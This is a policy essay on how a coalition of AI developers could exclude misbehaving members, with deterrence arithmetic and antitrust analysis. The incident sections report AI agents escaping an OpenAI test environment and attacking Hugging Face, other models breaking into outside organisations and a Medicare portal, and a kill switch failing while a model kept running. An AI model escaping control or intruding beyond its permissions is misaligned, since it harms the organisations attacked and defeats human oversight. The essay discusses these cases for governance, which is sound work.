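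Assigning responsibility for a breach is straightforward unless the company changes owners. OpenAI, for example, held Twitter's breach of contract against SpaceX, which acquired Twitter after the breach. A rule could attach the breach to the company that committed it, to its owner, or to the executives who ordered it. Attaching it to the owner would let SpaceX clear its record by selling Twitter, while attaching it to the company would pass the offence to a buyer with no breaches of its own.

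The group could solve most of these problems by requiring a court or arbitrator to find that the breach was deliberate, but few disputes between developers reach a ruling. OpenAI and SpaceX settled theirs with a new agreement, so this ground for exclusion would not have applied.

### Breaking one's own safety policy

Most frontier developers publish a safety policy. Holding a company to its own policy seems fair, but the company can change it.

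Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy ties the safeguards for a model to how dangerous its abilities are, and it originally committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would determine the pace of development.

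If Anthropic had been training a model without adequate safeguards on 23 February, with a competitor close behind, it would have had to pause or break its policy. A day later, it could have continued training without breaking the policy, although the model was no safer.

Anthropic announced the change publicly and gave a reason that many people would find persuasive, so the rewrite wasn't obviously misconduct. But it shows that this ground for exclusion measures whether a developer keeps its documents up to date as much as whether it is careful. OpenAI has less need to rewrite its policy, because the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework already lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

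Excluding developers for breaking their pledges also favours those that promise little. Anthropic had pledged to pause, so training a model could have put it in breach. A competitor that had never made that pledge could have trained the same model with the same safeguards and kept its membership.

A group could judge each model by the policy in force when its training began. Anthropic's old pledge would then have covered any model Anthropic was training on 24 February, and the weaker version would have applied only to models begun later. This rule would stop a developer from weakening its policy to avoid a breach it expected. Developers could still write weaker policies from the start, however, and the rule might encourage them to.

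### A serious incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from an OpenAI test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, no earlier case had verifiably shown a leading AI developer losing control of its own model in a formal test. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April.

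A rule that excluded every developer whose model broke into an outside organisation would remove both OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three companies planning the Standards Authority. It would probably exclude most other leading developers eventually, because Google, Meta and xAI also build agents that can run code and use the internet. The remaining members would lose access to findings from the two companies that had learned most from such failures.

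Outcomes are also a poor guide to fault. One developer may skip its safety checks and cause no harm, while another takes every reasonable precaution and still misses a flaw. A rule based only on outcomes would exclude only the second. It would also punish testing, since a developer that tests its agents thoroughly is more likely to provoke and notice unauthorised actions.

Attacks are easier to observe and trace than distillation, because a victim usually has a reason to investigate. But tracing can take time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

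### Hiding an incident

A disclosure rule would exclude a developer that knew about a serious incident and failed to report it in time. Under this rule, OpenAI and Anthropic could both stay if they had reported promptly after learning of their incidents. A developer with a single minor break-in would be excluded if it found the evidence in its records and did not report it for a year.

A 30-day deadline for disclosing incidents could run from the incident or from its discovery. Anthropic disclosed its April incidents on 30 July, so it would have missed a deadline that ran from the incidents themselves. Whether it would have met one that ran from discovery depends on when it found out about them. Starting at discovery is fairer, because a company can't report something it doesn't know about. But it rewards developers that avoid looking for incidents, so the rule should also require members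 to keep records of what their agents do and review them regularly.

The rule must also specify who should receive the report. A developer is not hiding anything if it warns the victim and a regulator immediately but waits for a repair before telling the public. It may have hidden the most important facts if it publishes a vague blog post without contacting the victim.

Excluding developers for concealing incidents separates fault from bad luck, because concealment is a choice. But outsiders may never learn of an incident that a developer hides successfully, and the rule then excludes only developers whose attempts at concealment fail. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September could help. Under the plan, as Holland & Knight describe it, evaluators would have access much like an employee's and would report incidents as they happened. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors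 who work inside large banks.

An on-site evaluator can miss an incident, or be reluctant to report a company that could end its access. But a manager who wanted to hide an incident would have to deceive the evaluator.

### Supplying or refusing military users

Early in 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over which uses of a model a developer may refuse. Anthropic already supplied Claude to the department but would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate.

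Anthropic held its position, and in late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. That designation is meant to keep a supplier out of defence work and is usually associated with foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the breakdown, and critics attacked it for not holding out alongside Anthropic.

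The department saw misconduct in Anthropic's refusal to allow its own government a lawful use, while OpenAI's critics saw it in OpenAI's decision to supply a customer that would not accept firm limits. A group that included both companies could not adopt either view as a ground for exclusion without condemning one of its members.

"Military users" would also need a definition. Anthropic sells to the American armed forces, but its September report treats weapons work by Claude users in China, Russia and Yemen as misuse. In one case Anthropic describes, a user who probably had links to the Chinese army asked Moonshot's Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person, and Moonshot secretly passed the request to Claude. A rule that excluded any developer whose model had served a foreign army would exclude Anthropic for something another company did without its knowledge.

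A group formed to share safety findings would do better not to exclude developers for supplying armed forces. Each developer can set its own limits by contract, and governments already decide which foreign armed forces a company may supply.

### How the six grounds compare

| Ground | Observed from outside? | Traced to the developer? | Separates fault from bad luck? | Would its authors accept it? |
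|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial distillation | Rarely, since the provider holds the records | Sometimes, though resellers hide the buyer | Yes, if the rule requires deception | Only on a narrow wording |
| Breach of contract | Usually only after a lawsuit or admission | Yes, until ownership changes | No | No, given their complaints about one another |
| Breaking one's own safety policy | Partly, since much of the conduct is internal | Yes | Partly | Yes, but each can rewrite its policy |
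| A serious incident | Often, because victims investigate | Usually, after some delay | No | No, since it would exclude OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Hiding an incident | Only if the secret comes out | Yes | Yes, if the developer knew | Probably |
| Supplying or refusing military users | Partly, since some contracts are secret | Yes for direct sales, less so through intermediaries | No, since the parties disagree on what the fault is | No |

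None of the six rules passes every test, but some failures are easier to fix than others. Better records and outside evaluators would make incidents harder to hide, but they would not fix a rule that punishes incidents themselves, because it would still treat accidents as misconduct.

### Making "not committed to safety" checkable

Drafters often begin with a phrase that everyone can support:

> The board may exclude a member that is not committed to safety.

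Outsiders cannot observe a commitment, and a hostile board could decide that almost any competitor lacks it. Three changes would make the clause checkable, though each removes part of the original idea.

The first step replaces the attitude with an act:

> The board may exclude a member that releases a frontier model without adequate safety testing.

Members can now argue about an event, but the clause no longer covers anything that happens before release. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on a research model that OpenAI was using internally, so the clause would not have applied. It also doesn't cover a developer that tests its models properly but dismisses employees who raise concerns.

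The second step replaces "adequate", which the board would have to judge, with a document and a date:

> The board may exclude a member that releases a frontier model without publishing, by the day of release, its test results for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control.

Anyone can check most of this by comparing dates. But the clause doesn't cover the quality of the tests, so a developer could comply by running three weak tests and publishing the results on time, while a careful developer that published a day late would break it. xAI would have broken the clause with Grok 4, however good its tests were, because the model's safety documentation came out late.

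The third step adds an outside finding and a chance to correct the mistake:

> If an outside auditor finds that a member has released a frontier model without publishing these results, the auditor must warn the member in writing. If the member has not published them within 14 days of the warning, the board must exclude it.

The warning lets the board tell an oversight from a refusal, and the word "must" prevents the board from sparing its friends. But the public could use an untested model for two weeks or more, and a cynical developer could wait for the warning after every release. The group could limit this by allowing only one warning a year. The board also could not excuse a member that had a good reason to withhold a test result, such as that it would help an attacker. An exception for dangerous details would solve that problem, but someone would have to decide which details qualify.

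The final clause does reasonably well on all four tests. But it covers far less than the phrase it replaced, so a reckless developer could remain a member for years if it filed its paperwork on time.

### Closed lists and open standards

A group could write several clauses like this and exclude members only under those clauses, much as FINRA does with its list. Or it could add a general clause for serious misconduct that nobody foresaw, as Norway did for its fund.

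Developers' conduct changes quickly, which favours an open standard over a closed list. In February 2026 Anthropic described distillers that sent Claude floods of repetitive prompts. By September it had also described developers that forwarded their own customers' conversations. A list written in March could easily have missed the second practice, and the developers responsible could have said they had broken no rule. A closed list also shows developers exactly how far they can go. For example, a developer with 14 days to publish its results will often take all 14.

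But the fairness of an open standard depends on who applies it. Norway's Council on Ethics did not compete with the companies it investigated. In a group of six frontier developers, the other five would gain customers if the accused left the market or lost its reputation. They might sincerely come to believe that releasing a cheap open-weight model was a serious violation of safety norms. A vague ground for exclusion could also make members less willing to share findings about their own failures, because they couldn't predict which admissions would later count against them.

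A closed list is therefore the better basis for exclusion in a group run by competitors. An outside investigator could still use an open standard to examine conduct that isn't on the list and publish the findings, and the group could then add that conduct to the list for future cases. The first developer to commit a new kind of misconduct would keep its membership. That is tolerable if the developer copied a model, but much less so if it knowingly exposed the public to a catastrophe. For harm on that scale, the group might keep an open standard for exclusion but let people who don't work for its members make the decision.

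## Choosing the penalty, who decides and the terms of return

After a group proves that a member broke a rule, it has to decide what to withhold. Suppose the member hid a break-in by its own agents. If the other members stop selling it model access or compute, its next model may be delayed by months, leaving more time to find out what went wrong. If they stop sending it safety findings, it can train as fast as before, but its users stay exposed to jailbreaks that every other member has fixed.

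Withholding compute can harm safety too, because a developer that is short of chips may cut testing to protect its product launch. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that developers pool compute for safety testing, partly to help smaller ones. A company that rents chips to a developer could take back those used for training and leave those used for testing, if it could tell the two apart.

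### Urgent warnings for excluded developers

The best reason to keep warning an excluded developer about safety flaws is that other people bear the harm if those flaws go unfixed. A criminal who wants help with a pathogen needs only one model that still has the flaw.

Two published proposals would send warnings to organisations outside a membership list. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) describes a clearinghouse that collects evidence of dangerous capabilities and passes the important reports to those who can defend against such capabilities. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a plan from an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, including Nvidia. Its draft principles include notifying any affected organisation promptly and putting learning ahead of blame or enforcement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative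 for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

The most serious objection is that warnings leak. Microsoft tells security companies about flaws in its products before it releases the fixes, so that they can protect customers. In July 2025 it cut back this early notice for companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government, which would include China. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft did this after investigating whether a leak had led to a series of attacks on its SharePoint software.

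Some findings also help a competitor build better models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that a developer shown a rival's test results may realise it is falling behind and cut its safety work to catch up. It suggests reporting only when a model passes a high danger threshold, which reveals less detail. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that joint research can expose sensitive knowledge, such as how a country's digital infrastructure works. These are good reasons to withhold research and detailed test results, but weaker reasons to withhold a short warning that a particular attack works.

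Microsoft's current rules show how a developer could share part of a finding. Microsoft gives its most restricted partners general information six hours before a fix comes out, but no proof-of-concept code (a working demonstration of the attack). Experienced partners get guidance five days ahead. Windows Central described a stricter version, in which Chinese companies would get the general description only when the fix came out. However, the restricted tier is for companies with a legal duty to disclose, and Microsoft suspends or removes partners that break their contracts. Its rules are therefore a useful model for writing a safe warning, but they set no precedent for sending one to an expelled company.

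A group of AI developers could tell an excluded developer what kind of attack works and how to block it, without sharing the prompt itself. This wouldn't keep some jailbreaks secret, because a one-sentence description is enough to rebuild them. It would also help less when an agent misbehaves. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that there is no patch to issue when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have reached. The excluded developer would need to know how the agent behaved, which the group may want to keep private.

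The next objection is that an excluded developer would free-ride, receiving warnings and contributing nothing. Microsoft requires its partners to report, 30 days after each monthly release, which flaws they have protected customers against. An AI group could ask an excluded developer for a similar report. If the developer didn't send one, the group could say so publicly and keep sending the warnings, because stopping them would punish the users again.

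The excluded developer should also accept limits on how it uses a warning. The Frontier Model Forum lets its members use shared information for nine safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards and planning for incidents. An excluded developer could agree to the same limits without rejoining.

With these safeguards, a group should keep sending an excluded developer warnings that come with a known fix. The remaining objection is that a developer has less reason to behave well if it would get the warnings anyway. How much less depends on what else it would lose by being excluded.

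### How long an exclusion has to last

A developer tempted to break a rule can compare what it gains now with what it may lose later. Exclusion for *T* periods deters it when

*p × s × (d + d² + … + dᵀ) ≥ g*

Here *p* is the chance that the group proves the breach, *s* is the value of membership in each period, and *g* is the gain from the breach. The discount factor *d* measures how much the developer cares about the future. If *d* is 0.9, a benefit of 10 is worth 9 today if it comes in the next period and 8.1 if it comes in the period after that.

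For example, *s* could be 10 and *g* 30, perhaps in millions of dollars, with *p* = 0.5. For permanent exclusion, the sum in brackets is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so a developer that is caught loses 90. The expected cost of a breach is then 45, which is more than *g* and so enough to deter it. For exclusion lasting three periods, the sum is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.439, and the expected cost is about 12, which is too little to deter a breach.

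| Length of exclusion | Sum in brackets | Expected cost of a breach | Deters a gain of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 periods | 2.44 | 12.2 | No |
| 6 periods | 4.22 | 21.1 | No |
| 10 periods | 5.86 | 29.3 | No |
| 11 periods | 6.18 | 30.9 | Yes |
| Permanent | 9.00 | 45.0 | Yes |

If a period is a year, eleven periods is longer than Anthropic or xAI has existed. Better evidence would shorten the term. If outside evaluators raised the chance of proof from 50% to 90%, five periods would be enough.

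Membership is worth less to a leading developer, which finds many flaws with its own staff. If the group's findings are worth only 5 to it in each period, its expected loss from permanent exclusion is 22.5, which no longer deters it. If they are worth 3, permanent exclusion fails to deter it even when the group is certain to prove the breach, because it would lose only 27. The developer that needs the group least is therefore the hardest to deter, and it may also have the most capable models. The other members would also be reluctant to expel it, since it probably supplies many of their findings.

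By the same arithmetic, exclusion deters less if the group keeps sending urgent warnings to excluded developers. If those warnings make up 4 of the 10, a developer risks only the other 6 by breaking a rule. The expected loss from permanent exclusion falls to 27, just too low to deter. If the warnings make up 2 of the 10, the expected loss is 36, which is still enough. A group that wants to share its warnings widely therefore needs something else of value to withhold, such as shared test sets or a vote on standards.

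How much a developer loses from exclusion depends as much on its impatience as on its need for cooperation. A developer that expects the race for the most powerful AI to end within a few years may have a discount factor of 0.7. Its expected loss from permanent exclusion would then be less than 12.

### Wrongful findings, delay and unclear evidence

The condition assumes that a group never punishes an innocent member. Suppose instead that an honest member has a 5% chance in each period of a wrongful finding that excludes it permanently. Its future membership is worth *V*, where

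*V = d × (s + 0.95 × V)*

In the next period the member receives *s* and then has a 95% chance of keeping its place. Solving this gives an honest member a value of about 62, nearly a third less than the 90 it would get if the group made no mistakes.

The errors also weaken deterrence. A breach now raises the developer's risk of exclusion from 5% to 50%, and the developer has less to lose if it is excluded. The expected loss from a breach is 0.45 × 62, or about 28, so permanent exclusion no longer deters a breach that gains 30.

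Even a much lower error rate would matter if a group judged every incident. The law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving their agents. A group that judged 10,000 such cases with a 1% error rate would make 100 wrong decisions.

Economists have studied punishment under unclear evidence since the 1980s, often using cartels as the example. *Repeated Games II* (Levin 2006) explains a model by Edward Green and Robert Porter in which firms agree to limit output but can see only the market price. If the price falls below a set level, the trigger price, they compete freely for *T* periods and then cooperate again. But the price also falls when demand happens to be weak, so the firms sometimes punish one another when nobody has cheated. Longer punishments deter cheating better, but the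 firms lose more profit in each price war. A lower trigger price causes fewer needless price wars but makes cheating more tempting.

A safety group would face the same choice after a leak. If somebody publishes a jailbreak that all six members had received, members may stop sharing altogether, even if it came from an outside researcher who found it independently. Levin also describes a later result by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin, who showed that sufficiently patient players can get close to full cooperation if, among other conditions, the evidence distinguishes one player's breach from another's. The group could improve its evidence by sending each member a slightly different version of the finding, so that a leaked copy would show which member it came from.

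In these models, every player sees the same evidence. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare treat private monitoring, in which each player has its own evidence, as a separate problem that makes cooperation harder. Distillation is a case of private monitoring because only the provider sees the records.

Slow decisions also weaken the threat. In the first example, if the group took four extra periods to prove a breach, the expected loss from permanent exclusion would drop from 45 to 29.5, which is again slightly too little to deter a breach.

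### Who should decide

A group could leave the decision to its founders, an independent panel, an auditor or a public agency. The speeds below are estimates, since no AI group has yet publicly expelled a developer.

| Decider | Conflict of interest | Access to evidence | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' vote | High, because they compete with the accused | Good for their own records, poor for the accused's | Days |
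| Independent panel | Lower, if members can't dismiss it | Whatever the rules oblige members to hand over | Weeks or months |
| Auditor | High if the accused chose and pays it | Best, inside the company it audits | Days if already on site, otherwise weeks |
| Public agency | No commercial stake, but political pressure | Strong where the law gives it powers | Months, except in an emergency |

Founders can act fast, but they may be judging their own complaint. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek, Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft joined OpenAI in investigating it, and Google shares information meant to detect distillation. If the Frontier Model Forum barred everyone with a stake from voting on DeepSeek, none of its four founders could vote.

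Musk has proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release. That would give members better evidence, though each tester would still gain from an unfavorable report on its rival.

A panel of outsiders does not compete with developers for customers. SAFE's draft calls for independent governance in which no single vendor can control the findings. But somebody has to appoint and fund the panel. Stan reports that the planners of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI have considered several well-known people as its chief executive. A well-known chief executive would do little to protect its independence if the founders could dismiss that person after an unwelcome decision. Fixed terms and several years' funding in advance would help more.

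Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. An auditor can examine internal records that a developer's competitors should not see. But Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, points out that developers can still choose their own auditors under the voluntary commitment they published with the White House. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. A new California law, AB 1405, partly addresses this problem by creating a state registry of AI auditors and setting standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

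An auditor also needs a standard to apply. CNA reports that the signatories of the White House Accord have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards, a month after they are due to hire their auditors.

Public agencies can compel answers, and since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office still works largely with the developers' own definitions, such as what counts as enough testing. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists statutory powers for model access and the power to stop a model among those missing from the law.

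An agency also can't act on an incident it doesn't know about. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Australia now plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report such incidents quickly.

Dividing the work would avoid the worst of these problems. An auditor whom the accused developer did not choose would establish the facts. An independent panel would hear the developer's answer and set the penalty. The founders could suspend the most sensitive sharing at once if a leak seemed to be continuing, but the suspension would lapse after 14 days unless the panel confirmed it. Cases that threatened a catastrophe would go to a public agency. The recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom unveiled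 in November would let California order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, which no group of competitors could do.

### From notice to expulsion, and back

Few breaches deserve expulsion. A group could start with a notice, suspend part of the benefit if the developer doesn't respond, and expel it only for deliberate or repeated misconduct. An invented ladder might look like this:

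| Step | Ground | What the developer loses | Evidence for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A late or incomplete report | Nothing for 30 days | The missing report and the reason for the delay |
| Partial suspension | No response to a notice, or a careless leak | Working attack details, shared test sets and its vote | An auditor's test of the repair, then 90 days without a repeat |
| Expulsion | Deliberate deception, or a third suspension in two years | Membership and everything except urgent warnings | A minimum term, surrender of what it gained, and an audit of its new controls |

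Urgent warnings continue at every step. Microsoft can also suspend a company from its programme and possibly expel it, but the published rules don't include terms for the company's return.

A ladder of penalties deters small breaches better than large ones. If partial suspension withholds 4 of the 10 for three periods, the developer's expected loss is about 5. That may be enough to make a developer file its reports on time, but far too little to stop one that would gain 30 from secretly copying a rival's model. A deliberate breach should therefore lead to expulsion, even the first time.

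Expulsion can be shorter if the developer must also give up what it gained. Suppose a developer that copied a model must delete it once the group proves the breach, and that deletion removes the whole gain of 30. Four periods of exclusion would take away about another 31, for a total loss of about 61. With a 50% chance of proof, the expected loss is about 30.5, so four periods with deletion deter as well as eleven without it. The developer would also have a reason to delete the model, because it would lose 30 by doing so but gain about 59 from returning after four periods. In practice it would keep some of the gain, such as money from past sales, so the exclusion would need to be somewhat longer.

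Wherever possible, an excluded developer's repair should be tested before the developer is allowed to return. On 20 September 2026, an automatic kill switch failed and the model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Fladgate. An auditor that had only read a developer's report that the switch was installed would have counted it as a working safeguard.

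Competitors may keep a developer out too long because they are gaining its customers, or let it back too soon because they need its findings or its business. OpenAI decided within about three months to keep supplying SpaceX, and a developer that expects similar treatment won't take a permanent exclusion seriously. The panel should therefore not be able to shorten the minimum term. Once the term ends and the auditor has confirmed the evidence, the developer should return automatically unless the panel gives written reasons within 30 days for keeping it out.

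## Checking a joint exclusion against competition law

A penalty can be fair to a developer and still break competition law. A lawyer checking an exclusion first asks whether one company refused to deal on its own or several competitors agreed to refuse. The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, treats the two cases separately. Section 2 forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals unfairly. Section 1 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, even if no company involved has a monopoly. Under either section, a company or consumer that proves a loss can recover three times the amount.

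### When one company refuses alone

An American company can usually turn away a customer, even for being a competitor. The Supreme Court upheld this freedom in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), even though Verizon had broken a telecommunications law. Verizon owned the local telephone network in New York, and a 1996 law required it to let competitors use the network. It filled their orders badly, and a customer of one competitor sued under the Sherman Act. The Court reasoned that companies would invest less if they had to share what they built, that judges are badly placed to set the terms of sharing, and that forcing competitors to negotiate might help them collude.

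The same reasoning would probably protect Anthropic if it refused to sell Claude to OpenAI for purely commercial reasons.

The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint ticket to all four. The larger company demanded a bigger share of the revenue and ended the joint ticket when the smaller one refused. The larger company then would not sell its rival lift tickets, even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because it had given up profitable sales to weaken a rival and could not offer a good business reason. In *Trinko*, the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the limit of what section 2 forbids.

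A developer would also need monopoly power, or a realistic prospect of getting it, to break section 2. OpenAI's notice to Cursor resembled *Aspen Skiing* in one way, because it threatened to end a profitable relationship of several years. But OpenAI was far from Cursor's only supplier. A developer would be at greater risk of liability if it had the only model that could do a certain job.

California will add its own ban on monopolisation in 2027, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The ban will give public authorities another way to challenge a developer that acts alone in refusing customers.

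### When competitors have agreed

An agreement can be unwritten, but companies don't break section 1 just by acting alike. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, not only similar behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic could both ban the same distiller without breaking section 1 if each decided for itself.

Suppose Anthropic sends OpenAI the network addresses of some accounts it suspects of distillation. If OpenAI checks its own records and then decides to close the accounts, it has made its own decision to refuse those customers. If the two companies promised beforehand to close any account that either one reported, they have agreed not to deal with those customers. The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange this kind of information. In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust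 division, declined to comment specifically on their work but said that his team monitored the area, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers' main evidence is that executives of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly supported Amodei's pacing proposal on the day he published it. The case will test how little evidence is enough to show an agreement. The subscribers accept that any of the companies may slow down alone, but they object to the companies doing so together because it would make their subscriptions less valuable.

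The evidence of an agreement looks thin so far. The executives supported a general idea, and Amodei did not specify in his proposal how much anyone would slow down or for how long. He also asked the government to help because he knew that coordination might be illegal. But a court can infer an agreement from later conduct, so the September statements would look much worse if all four companies then delayed their models by similar amounts.

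The complaint also cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several developers asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. This is even weaker evidence, because the Supreme Court has let competitors lobby together since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), even for a law that would harm their rivals.

A company can also reach an illegal agreement with its customers. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports an argument from the competition-policy publication ProMarket that Project Glasswing may break section 1, because only members could use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Whether it does depends largely on who chose the members. If Anthropic alone chose them, it was selecting its own customers. If Google had joined on condition that Anthropic kept xAI out, two competitors would have agreed to exclude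 a third. Nothing public suggests that this happened.

### Five American cases

Competitors that agree not to deal with another company are carrying out a group boycott. American courts judge such agreements under one of two rules. Under the per se rule, they treat this type of agreement as illegal without measuring its effects, as they do with price-fixing. Under the rule of reason, they weigh the agreement's harm to competition against any benefits to it. The boycotting companies usually lose under the per se rule and often win under the rule of reason, so the court's choice of rule can decide the case.

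The Associated Press was a news agency owned cooperatively by more than 1,200 newspapers when the US government sued it in the 1940s. Members could not sell their news to outsiders. A newspaper that didn't compete with a member could join fairly easily, but a competitor, such as the *Chicago Sun*, had to pay a large sum and win a majority vote of the members unless the member it competed with waived these conditions. In 1945 the Supreme Court held that these rules were illegal, even though the *Sun* could buy news from other agencies. The agency could still choose its members, but it could no longer consider whether an applicant would compete with an existing member.

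In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the American Gas Association, whose members included gas suppliers and burner makers, tested gas burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant claimed that its burner was at least as safe as approved models, but that the association had rejected it twice, using tests that were not objective and that Radiant's competitors influenced. It also claimed that gas suppliers then refused to provide gas for the burner. The Supreme Court held that this conduct, if proven, violated the Sherman Act, even if the loss of one small manufacturer would hardly affect the public.

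In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), a Dallas securities dealer depended on private telephone lines to member firms of the exchange. The exchange ordered its members to cut the lines and refused to tell him why. The exchange's duty under federal law to discipline its members might have justified the order, but the Supreme Court held that the exchange still had to give the dealer notice, reasons and a hearing. A hearing might have revealed a mistake, and having to give reasons would have discouraged the exchange from acting on improper grounds.

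In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended a rule in its code of ethics that forbade engineers to discuss prices until a client had chosen one of them. It argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners, and that buildings and bridges might then collapse. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so competitors could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition was dangerous.

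*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) made it legally easier for a group to expel a member. About 100 office-supply shops bought goods through a cooperative and shared its profits. The cooperative expelled one of them, Pacific, without notice or a hearing. It said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership, while Pacific said it was expelled because it also ran a competing wholesale business. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion could be treated as automatically illegal, under the per se rule, only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something Pacific needed to compete. The lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal, because the cooperative was not relying on a regulatory duty to excuse it, as the stock exchange had in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963).

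### A checklist

These cases suggest five questions about any joint exclusion:

1. **Do the members have market power?** Outsiders can ignore a small buying group like Northwest, but not all the leading suppliers at once.
2. **Does the excluded company need the benefit to compete?** Radiant couldn't sell a burner that no one would supply with gas, whereas Pacific could still buy stationery elsewhere.
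3. **Are the criteria objective?** The group should publish them, apply them to its own members, and ignore whether an applicant would take anyone's customers.
4. **Did the company get notice, reasons and a hearing?** These don't make a bad rule lawful, but a group that skips them will struggle to show that it acted for a good reason.
5. **Is the exclusion no wider than its purpose requires?** The purpose must also be one a court will accept, and preventing competition is not.

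A group can fail one of these tests and still win, because judges weigh the answers together.

Market power would be an immediate problem for a group of frontier developers. In guidelines issued in 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC said they would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members had no more than 20% of the market. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. AI Central reports that a think tank, ICLE, has proposed a threshold of 25% for joint research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would almost certainly exceed either figure, so their lawyers would need good answers to the other four questions.

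### European rules

EU law applies similar tests in a different order. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition. Such an agreement is still allowed if the companies show that it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, includes only necessary restrictions, and leaves real competition in the market. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a breach.

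In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about a proposed football Super League. FIFA and UEFA organise football competitions themselves, but they also required other organisers to get their approval and threatened to punish clubs and players who joined an unapproved league. The court held that a private body with this power over its competitors needs transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria for its decisions. A group of developers that decides which rivals may launch a model would need such criteria too.

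The Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors deal directly with standards. A standard-setting agreement normally raises no concern if:

- any competitor can take part in setting the standard;
- the procedure is transparent;
- nobody has to comply with the standard;
- any company can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could fail the first condition if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write its benchmarks before others join. That wouldn't make it illegal, but the founders would have to defend the arrangement based on its effects on competition.

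A dominant company that refuses access on its own comes under Article 102. The Court of Justice usually asks whether the competitor can survive without access, a test from a 1998 case about an Austrian newspaper that wanted to use a rival's home-delivery network. Legal 500 reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the Commission adopted new guidance on how dominant companies exclude rivals. The EU's competition chief seems unlikely to welcome a joint slowdown, judging by the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

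### The 2014 statement on cyber threats

Companies that share safety findings in the United States rely heavily on an April 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC. The agencies said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise competition concerns. They meant technical details such as a virus's signature, the address an attack came from, or a way to block it.

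The same reasoning applies well to sharing a jailbreak. If Google tells OpenAI which prompt bypasses OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI learns what to repair but nothing about Google's prices, customers or plans. Both companies can still compete as hard as before, with safer products.

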